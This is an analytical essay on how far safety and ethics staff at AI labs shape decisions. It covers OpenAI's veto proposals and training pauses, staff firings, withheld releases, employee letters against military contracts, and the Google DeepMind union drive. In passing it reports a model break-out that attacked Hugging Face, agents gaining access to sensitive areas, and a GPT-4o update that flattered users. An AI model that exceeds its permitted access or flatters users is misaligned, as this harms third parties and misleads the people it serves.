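OpenAI has gone further for training than for releases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the reviewers of this documentation would include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them should be able to veto the run.

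If OpenAI carries out these proposals, its head of safety will have real decision-making authority. The guidelines would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any accident, including in their performance reviews. That could offset the incentive to favour speed that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. According to IT之家, OpenAI has begun implementing the proposals and expects to revise them.

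A veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. The head of safety might be fired after using it once, or might have been chosen for seldom objecting. A veto still makes caution easier, because the run stops unless someone acts to overturn the decision, whereas a chief executive can disregard advice without doing anything colleagues would notice.

Less senior staff gained a narrower power a month earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to signs that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Staff can't use this power to block the next model just because they think it is a bad idea.

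### Interviews with ethics staff

Formal procedures don't show how often managers follow safety staff's advice. Most research on that question is about people who work on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", usually at large technology companies. Their work covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff had little authority because they lacked support from senior leaders, so they had to win people over by diplomacy. Product teams were mostly friendly to them, and one interviewee described colleagues as happy to help. The study drew on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of industry talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics focus. The smallest of their companies had about 6,000 employees.

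Even colleagues who were friendly to ethics staff had launch deadlines, and they tended to leave a problem alone if fixing it would delay a launch. The companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics staff could rarely prove that they had prevented a harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Those who pressed a concern anyway took a personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

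Ali and colleagues explain this with an idea from sociology called decoupling, in which an organisation publishes a policy but ignores it, or follows it carefully without achieving its purpose. An example of the second would be a lab that ran every test in its framework and then released the model regardless of the results. The researchers also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80 per cent of whom had made recommendations that were not carried out.

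For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 engineers, managers and researchers in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. These workers too had little authority over products. They made the most progress when they presented a problem as one of legal compliance or product quality. Concerns that fitted neither description got much less attention, and speculative harms were hard to explain to product teams. This is discouraging for frontier safety, whose researchers worry most about harms that have not happened yet.

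A much larger body of work suggests that conditions have improved somewhat. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more guidelines and software tools for it, but staff still often lacked training and support from their organisations.

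The review also shows that evidence on influence is limited. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviewees can describe the advice that managers rejected, but they may not know what managers would have done without them. People who agree to be interviewed are also a selected group. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

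Safety staff at frontier labs probably have more influence than the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. The labs' frameworks require safeguards when some test results reach a threshold, so a researcher can point to the threshold instead of arguing about values. Safety staff are also hard to replace, and some executives share their worries. New laws have strengthened the compliance argument, which worked best for the ethics staff. But frontier labs face at least as much pressure to launch as the ethics staff's companies, and they reorganise often.

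An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 closely resembles what Ali and colleagues heard. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that before an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some expert testers warned that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because standard test scores looked good and users who tried it liked it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company concluded that releasing it had been the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

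The testers had no authority over the release decision and only an impression to set against the figures. Their warning still gave OpenAI a reason to change the procedure afterwards. A company may take advice more seriously after ignoring a warning that proved right, but that would be a poor way to learn about a model capable of serious harm.

### When staff take the mission seriously

Decoupling is harder when employees believe what their company says about itself. The sociologist Catherine Turco described such a case in *Difficult Decoupling* (2012), an ethnography of a company she called Motherhood, Inc. The company sold services and products to new and expectant mothers, and its leaders presented it as a source of support for women at a vulnerable time. Employees adopted this view and resisted when the leaders pushed for more aggressive selling, because they thought it betrayed the mothers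 they were there to help.

The leaders had wanted the mission to make a commercial business acceptable, but it also gave employees a standard by which to judge them. The same could happen at a frontier lab. If a lab has spent years telling recruits that it will put safety before speed and then rushes a release, it may lose the cooperation of the people it needs to build the next model. That risk could restrain even managers who don't believe in the mission.

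The comparison is limited because employees who deal with customers can resist in every conversation, by leaving out a sales pitch they dislike, whereas a release is a single central decision. Most researchers can't withhold their contribution once they have done the work. They can decline to sign off a test or to help with the next project, but both are more visible and riskier than leaving out a pitch. Researchers may also disagree about what the mission requires, since some believe that a careful lab has to stay ahead.

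### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI used a safety mission directly to recruit researchers for its Superalignment team. It announced the team in July 2023, under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, and invited researchers to apply. Computing power is what AI researchers need most for their experiments, so the promise was a reason to believe OpenAI was serious.

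In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. No release depended on the promise, but the episode shows that safety staff couldn't enforce even a public commitment made to them.

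In the same month, OpenAI formed the board committee that can delay releases. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that the company announced the committee as it started training its next major model. OpenAI therefore strengthened board oversight just as its safety researchers lost their team and leaders.

Safety staff may also have lost some control over what they published. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo knew the company firsthand, but he was also a critic of it and could only guess at some of his former colleagues' reasons for leaving.

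In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people formed in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission inside and outside OpenAI. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Mission Alignment had not run the main safety tests or approved releases, so its closure probably mattered more as a signal than for its effect on any particular model.

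The Preparedness team was more important, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin objected in the original article that no single team had an overview of all the risks any longer.

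Under this arrangement, specialists who work close to the people building a model may hear about problems sooner but may find it harder to object to a colleague's launch. If the head of safety can veto a training run in practice, having all the specialists report to her could give their warnings more weight than a separate team's warnings had.

### Dismissals

Ryan Beiermeister was a vice-president at OpenAI who led the team that writes rules for how people may use its products. She opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults, and warned colleagues that OpenAI couldn't keep such material away from teenagers well enough. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, gives the company's reason as sexual discrimination against a male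 colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The order of events fits retaliation, but it would be the same if a manager who opposed a product had also mistreated a colleague. Only the company's internal investigation could show which happened, and it isn't public. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely after staff and investors expressed concern. Beiermeister's side may therefore have prevailed after she had gone, though investors have a kind of influence that staff lack.

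Another dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-out that July, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their replies. Korbak said the company had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said she was fired for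 opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had later asked its IT staff to remove that access. OpenAI didn't publish the details or link the firings to METR or to the incident.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up. Current employees don't know the details either, and the three warned in a joint letter that abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI could have acted properly and still lost some of the warnings it needs. But a company has good reason to protect secrets, including dangerous ones, so it can't exempt safety researchers from its rules.

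The letter also raised a more specific fear, that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI didn't end that work. In November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. This is evidence that OpenAI didn't want to get rid of METR, although public attention to the firings may have made it harder to do so.

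### Releases that labs held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company.

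Anthropic's decision to give up the chance to be first when it had a working model is one of the most convincing examples of restraint. But Anthropic was then a small company run by founders who had left OpenAI together, and they didn't need their staff to persuade them to be cautious. The decision is therefore better evidence of how leaders with a safety mission act than of how much influence recruits have over leaders.

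The decision to delay OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, also came from an executive. In July 2025 Altman postponed it for the second time that summer, saying the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a statement quoted by Samaa TV. OpenAI released the model in early August. Safety staff would have run the additional tests, and may have asked for them, but an executive concerned only with the company's reputation would also have hesitated to make a release it couldn't undo.

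In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reports the decision, and The Slop reports that roughly 50 organisations got access. Anthropic said its scaling policy hadn't required the restriction, so its leaders went beyond the written rules.

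Altman suggested a less flattering motive, comparing the approach to telling customers that a bomb was about to fall on them and adding, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." A restricted release can advertise a model's power while the company charges a few large customers for it. But three weeks later, as The Slop points out, Altman limited OpenAI's own GPT-5.5-Cyber to a vetted group of defenders. The two companies had found the same danger, the same way of selling, or both.

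What staff contributed is easier to see in the case of GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests and expert assessments suggested that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level in its framework and was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

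On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

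The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, and its *Safety overview* lists stronger protections against harmful use. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time the extra tests added.

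Safety staff could influence these decisions through the evaluations they ran, which set off the first announcement, and through a framework OpenAI had published in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at that level, but the text is slightly weaker. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development and lets the company decide whether that takes a pause. Still, once the evaluators reported that they couldn't rule out the Critical level, executives couldn't continue as before without visibly breaking the company's own rules.

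The Hugging Face attack makes safety staff's influence over releases hard to measure. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically, but its announcement lists the incident first among its reasons for acting. The company had also stopped some research immediately after the attack. According to IT之家, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, as reports accumulated of AI agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas.

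Believing in safety doesn't settle whether a pause is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic, the lab that recruits hardest on its mission, said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's staff may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have trusted their own company too much. OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that had just slowed Astra down. How much influence its evaluators keep will depend on whether the new version still obliges executives to act when a test can't rule out a danger.

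## Employee letters and union drives, and what followed

Staff who can't block a decision can still object to it together. Signing an open letter requires much less sacrifice than resigning, and it shows management how many people share the objection. If the signatories would be hard to replace, management may also worry that ignoring them could lead some to leave. Most letters contain no threat, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together.

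The largest letters at frontier labs have mainly been about military contracts, not tests or release dates. They are therefore better evidence of how much power staff have over management than of whether staff make research safer. The two questions overlap, though, because limiting what customers may do with a model is one kind of safer practice.

The table compares five letters. The shares are of each company's whole workforce (for Google, that of its parent, Alphabet). Most of these employees don't work on AI, so the share among AI researchers was probably much higher.

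| Letter | Demand | Signatures and rough share of staff | What management did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Google should stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | About 3,000 (3 to 4%) | Announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract | Bad publicity; a contract that Google could simply let expire |
| Dragonfly, August 2018 | Google should give staff more information and a say in ethical review, after news of a censored search engine for China | About 1,400 (1 to 2%) | Ended the project by July 2019 | Attacks from politicians; objections from Google's privacy team |
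| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 900 at the two companies (under 0.5%) | OpenAI signed a deal the next day and amended it within days; Google signed in April | Customers and legal experts also criticised OpenAI's deal |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Google should refuse all classified work for the Pentagon | Over 600, later about 1,000 (0.3 to 0.5%) | Signed a classified deal the same day | Rivals had accepted similar terms; the government had punished Anthropic for refusing |
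| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,171, later over 1,300 (under 1%) | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Executives signed it themselves |

### Project Maven and Dragonfly

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Google's role became public in March 2018, and about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it the next month, according to Belfield. Google's leaders at first refused to back down, and several employees resigned. In June the company said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published AI principles. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that these included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October Google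 also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

Maven is the clearest case of staff changing a decision at a large AI company, because Google's leaders had defended the work before they gave it up. It is much less clear that the change made anyone safer, because the programme continued without Google. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Palantir, a company that sells software to armed forces, now sells Maven, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has used it to select targets in the war with Iran, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

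In August 2018 the press revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter about it. Belfield quotes an accompanying email in which two anonymous employees complained that relying on individuals to organise against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November several hundred employees publicly asked Google to cancel Dragonfly, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended it. By then American politicians had attacked the project, and Google's own privacy team had objected to how it used search data. Staff therefore deserve some of the credit, but probably less than for Maven.

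Google's biggest protest that year was about how the company handled sexual harassment, not about AI. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day. The protest helped end forced arbitration, which had required full-time employees to take sexual harassment complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 Claude had become the first AI model in the US military's most sensitive systems. The Pentagon wanted to revise the contract so that it could use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that could decide to strike without direct human oversight.

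The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits a good deal of surveillance. Legal experts whom Nolan cites say government agencies can buy commercially available data about people and use AI to combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A contract that banned only unlawful surveillance would have allowed this.

Defence officials said they did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or to deploy autonomous weapons quickly. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They also feared that Anthropic might question how they were using Claude at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied.

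On Thursday 26 February, with the talks close to collapse, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided". "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote of the Pentagon. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that over 160 people from Google and over 40 from OpenAI had signed by that evening, some of them anonymously.

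Their reasoning was sound. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its Grok models weren't a full substitute for Claude. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have been short of good alternatives. But it needed only one of them to agree. If each company had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the other, both would refuse only about half the time. The letter could show executives at each company what some of the other's staff wanted, but the executives needed to know what their counterparts would do.

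That same evening Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that he would look for a classified deal that excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. The next day Anthropic's talks collapsed. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. The Pentagon gave the armed forces and all defence contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI had reached its own deal.

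In March Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the decision. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic, warning that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness. Employees rarely help a competitor in court, though these signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

Anthropic, the lab that recruits hardest on safety, did give something up when it refused the Pentagon's terms. It lost government business and risked much more, while its rivals accepted the terms. But Amodei made the decision, and no staff letter forced him to. He may have known that many employees would revolt if he agreed, or he may have refused regardless of what they thought. The red lines were also narrow, since they let the military use Claude to help choose targets as long as a human made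 the decision to strike.

### OpenAI amends its deal

OpenAI's original contract restricted surveillance using "private information", a term that did not cover data the government could buy, such as location records and browsing histories. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal out on Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Axios reported that Altman had by then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, to rework the contract. Under the new wording, the military could not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with commercially acquired data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract before they could use the system. The two sides had agreed on this wording but had not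 yet signed it.

The letter's signatories got part of what they wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording a significant improvement regarding surveillance, but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

Staff had put pressure on Altman. Many had signed the letter, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was "worth it". OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal, but only after the company had agreed to amend it. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which suggested that customers were switching in protest. Because staff and customers objected at the same time, nobody can say how much of the change to the deal was due to staff.

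Staff and customers may have persuaded Altman to ask for the change, but he got it because the Pentagon didn't mind agreeing. One official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance. If the Pentagon had no plans for such surveillance, it lost little by promising OpenAI not to carry it out, and it kept a supplier it needed.

### Google signs anyway

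In late April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They argued that if the military used Google's models on classified systems, the company couldn't know how they were being used, so the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in serious harm was to refuse all classified work. This demand went further than the one in February, which would have allowed such work within limits.

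Google signed a classified contract on the same day. The Decoder reports that it covers "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Bullock thinks this wording has no legal force, because the Pentagon could use the system for those purposes without breaching the contract. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety measures. Google's contract was the weaker of the two, although its staff had asked for more than OpenAI's staff did.

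Google called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures had since grown to around a thousand.

Google signed the contract on the day it received the letter, so it obviously did not spend long considering it. This doesn't prove that an earlier protest would have worked, because management knew about the objections well before April. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and Google's leaders had also learned from the February letter what many researchers thought.

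### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Belfield attributes the successes of 2018 partly to bargaining power, which depends on how much one side can make the other lose if they fail to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. Belfield takes five sources of this power from labour economics: what the company sells, how bargaining is organised, how skilled the work is, how scarce workers are, and how committed they are to acting together. In 2020 Belfield judged that all of these except the organisation of bargaining favoured AI researchers, but was less sure that researchers would remain scarce and united.

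In 2026, Google still sold mainly to the public, which made it more sensitive to bad publicity than a company like Palantir with a few large clients. OpenAI's retreat shows that such publicity can make a company back down. But customers have to notice, and Google's deal attracted much less attention than OpenAI's. The researcher told Nolan that even some people inside Google hadn't heard of the letter, because the company had never clearly announced that it was negotiating.

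Organising had also become harder. Few technology workers belonged to unions in 2018, and many had signed confidentiality agreements, but Google's staff could easily reach each other. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This may help explain why support fell from about one employee in 30 in 2018 to one in 300 on the day of the April letter. Some employees may also have changed their minds about military work, or joined Google after such work had become normal.

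Current and former employees also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting. These probably matter more for Google's ordinary engineers than for its AI researchers. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and worries about losing people. Yet a letter with many signatories from Google DeepMind did worse than the Maven letter, so being hard to replace isn't enough. Automation may weaken researchers' position later, but it can't be the main reason they lost in April 2026.

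In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website. For nearly seven years staff had been able to object that a military contract broke the company's own rules. Without the pledge, they had to argue that the contract was wrong, which ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had found harder. But management removed the pledge because it had already changed its mind about this kind of work, so the removal partly reflected how little influence staff already had.

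The biggest change was in how much Google stood to lose by giving in to its staff. In 2018 it could drop Maven and lose little more than the contract. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have put Google in the same position as Anthropic, and Google's leaders had just seen how the government treated Anthropic. Belfield's five factors mostly cover how much staff can harm a company by resisting, with much less on what the company loses by doing what they want.

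Suppose, using invented figures, that a staff revolt would cost Google $50 million in either year. Management would give in if doing so meant losing a $20 million contract, but would hold out if it meant risking $500 million of government business, even if the staff were just as skilled, scarce and determined as before.

Belfield also suggests that AI researchers could act as "veto players", meaning that the government and company managers would need their agreement before AI companies build autonomous weapons. The events of 2026 count against this. Staff never had a formal veto, and even in 2018 their informal one covered only their own company. A customer that can choose between half a dozen suppliers needs only one where staff don't object or managers ignore their objections.

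Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that because governments depend on powerful technology companies, they have little reason to restrain them, and that AI workers should act as a check instead. This position paper, which presents no new data, also observes that resistance among such workers seems to have lessened. The April letter suggests that one reason is that a government that wants a company's technology badly enough can reward or punish the company far more than its staff can.

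Staff have stronger tactics than a letter. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its research centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it wouldn't work on such weapons. It may never have intended to, but the boycott threatened to end its collaboration with 50 experts. By contrast, most of the people who signed the Google letter in April 2026 went back to work on Gemini.

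### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addressed the US government rather than the signatories' employers, asking it to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

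Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the number of signatures on 28 July, the day the press first reported the letter. She points out that the letter asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for a pause.

The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The letter could hardly put pressure on executives who had signed it, so at Anthropic and OpenAI it is best read as management's own position, shared by many staff. At Google and Meta, where senior people signed but the companies weren't reported to have endorsed the letter, staff may have taken a position that their employers had not.

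The position was also easy for a company to take, because a company gives up nothing by asking a government to develop tools, and any eventual limits would bind its competitors too. Some signatories wanted the labs to do more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone.

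The letter might still help staff in later arguments. An executive who has publicly agreed that the industry may need to buy time will find it harder to dismiss an employee who asks for a month's delay. The employees of Turco's Motherhood, Inc. similarly held their leaders to their word. Outsiders would see the letter's effect only if a lab revealed why it delayed a particular model.

### Did the letter lead to the training pauses?

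Fortune reported that the training pauses of 2026 were partly a response to the letter's concerns. The order of events mostly fits this, since OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after the letter. However, OpenAI had already stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face attack, probably before the letter appeared.

The letter's content fits the pauses less well, because its signatories hadn't asked any company to pause. They wanted tools for slowing all frontier AI development together, because they thought competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. OpenAI then slowed down alone for a few weeks, which is evidence that competition leaves a company more freedom than the letter implied, at least briefly and after a frightening incident.

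OpenAI's stated reasons were the attack and the test results for GPT-6 Astra, which also suggests that the letter was not a major cause. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the same letter, but the company saw no need for a pause in August as long as it followed its own safeguards. If the letter had been a major cause, the two companies' responses should have been more alike.

The letter may have had a smaller effect. Pachocki had just endorsed the idea that the industry might need more time, which could have made it easier for him to support a pause and for OpenAI to announce it without looking weak. But the attack, the test results and OpenAI's existing safety framework are enough to explain why the company paused. The letter's effect was probably limited, at most, to lengthening the pauses or making the company more open about them.

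### The DeepMind union drive

A company can ignore a letter from its employees, but in Britain it has to negotiate with a union that wins recognition, which then bargains for a whole group of staff. In early May 2026, days after Google signed its Pentagon contract, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted to seek recognition.

The union reported a 98 per cent vote in favour of recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) notes that only CWU members took part, while recognition would cover around 1,000 people at the London office. The vote therefore does not show how many of the members' colleagues agreed.

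The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for each employee's right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds. They spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage, and that their aim had always been to make controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

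Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and its partner, Unite, could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can make an employer recognise a union. In its statement *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU said it expected a formal ballot of staff within months.

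The law was becoming more helpful to unions. New legislation had simplified the recognition process in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

The application to the Central Arbitration Committee followed on 12 November, and the ballot had not yet been held at the beginning of December. Steinhorn writes that the ballot covers 1,200 staff and that the union will win if more of them vote yes than no. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote and that most of those who do will vote yes. That could mean only about 300 yes votes, a quarter of the people the union would represent, and a union with so little active support might not worry management much.

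Even a clear victory may not give staff a say over military contracts. Google DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which projects people work on. Their argument is reasonable, since the statutory procedure covers pay, hours and holidays. The two unions listed the same subjects in an earlier campaign at Google UK, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. Google could agree to discuss ethics as well, but the Central Arbitration Committee couldn't force it to. A recognised union would still have a permanent organisation inside the lab and its own ways of reaching staff, which would partly replace the mailing lists that Google closed.

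Staff may already have won a concession on a different issue, the contract clauses that limit what they can say about the company. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, had resigned over Google's military contracts. She also made public her employment contract, which barred researchers for life from expressing negative opinions about Google DeepMind. In November, researchers asked Google to remove contract clauses that they said could silence warnings about AI (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts.

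That would matter more for safety than the Pentagon letters did, because a researcher who can't criticise a lab can't warn outsiders about its models. In 2024 the "Right to Warn" letter asked labs to give up clauses that forbid such criticism. But Steinhorn relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, who have reason to present the campaign as a success. The publicity around Liguori's resignation probably did more than the union.

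The right to refuse work would let researchers object to one project without leaving the company, so the lab would keep people who might otherwise resign and whose criticism it needs. Researchers could delay a project if many of them refused to work on it, or if a few who were especially hard to replace did. But if five people on a team of fifty refused, a manager could reassign them and continue with the other forty-five, who would be less likely to raise the same concerns. The independent ethics body could have more influence over releases, provided Google gave it the authority to stop a project.

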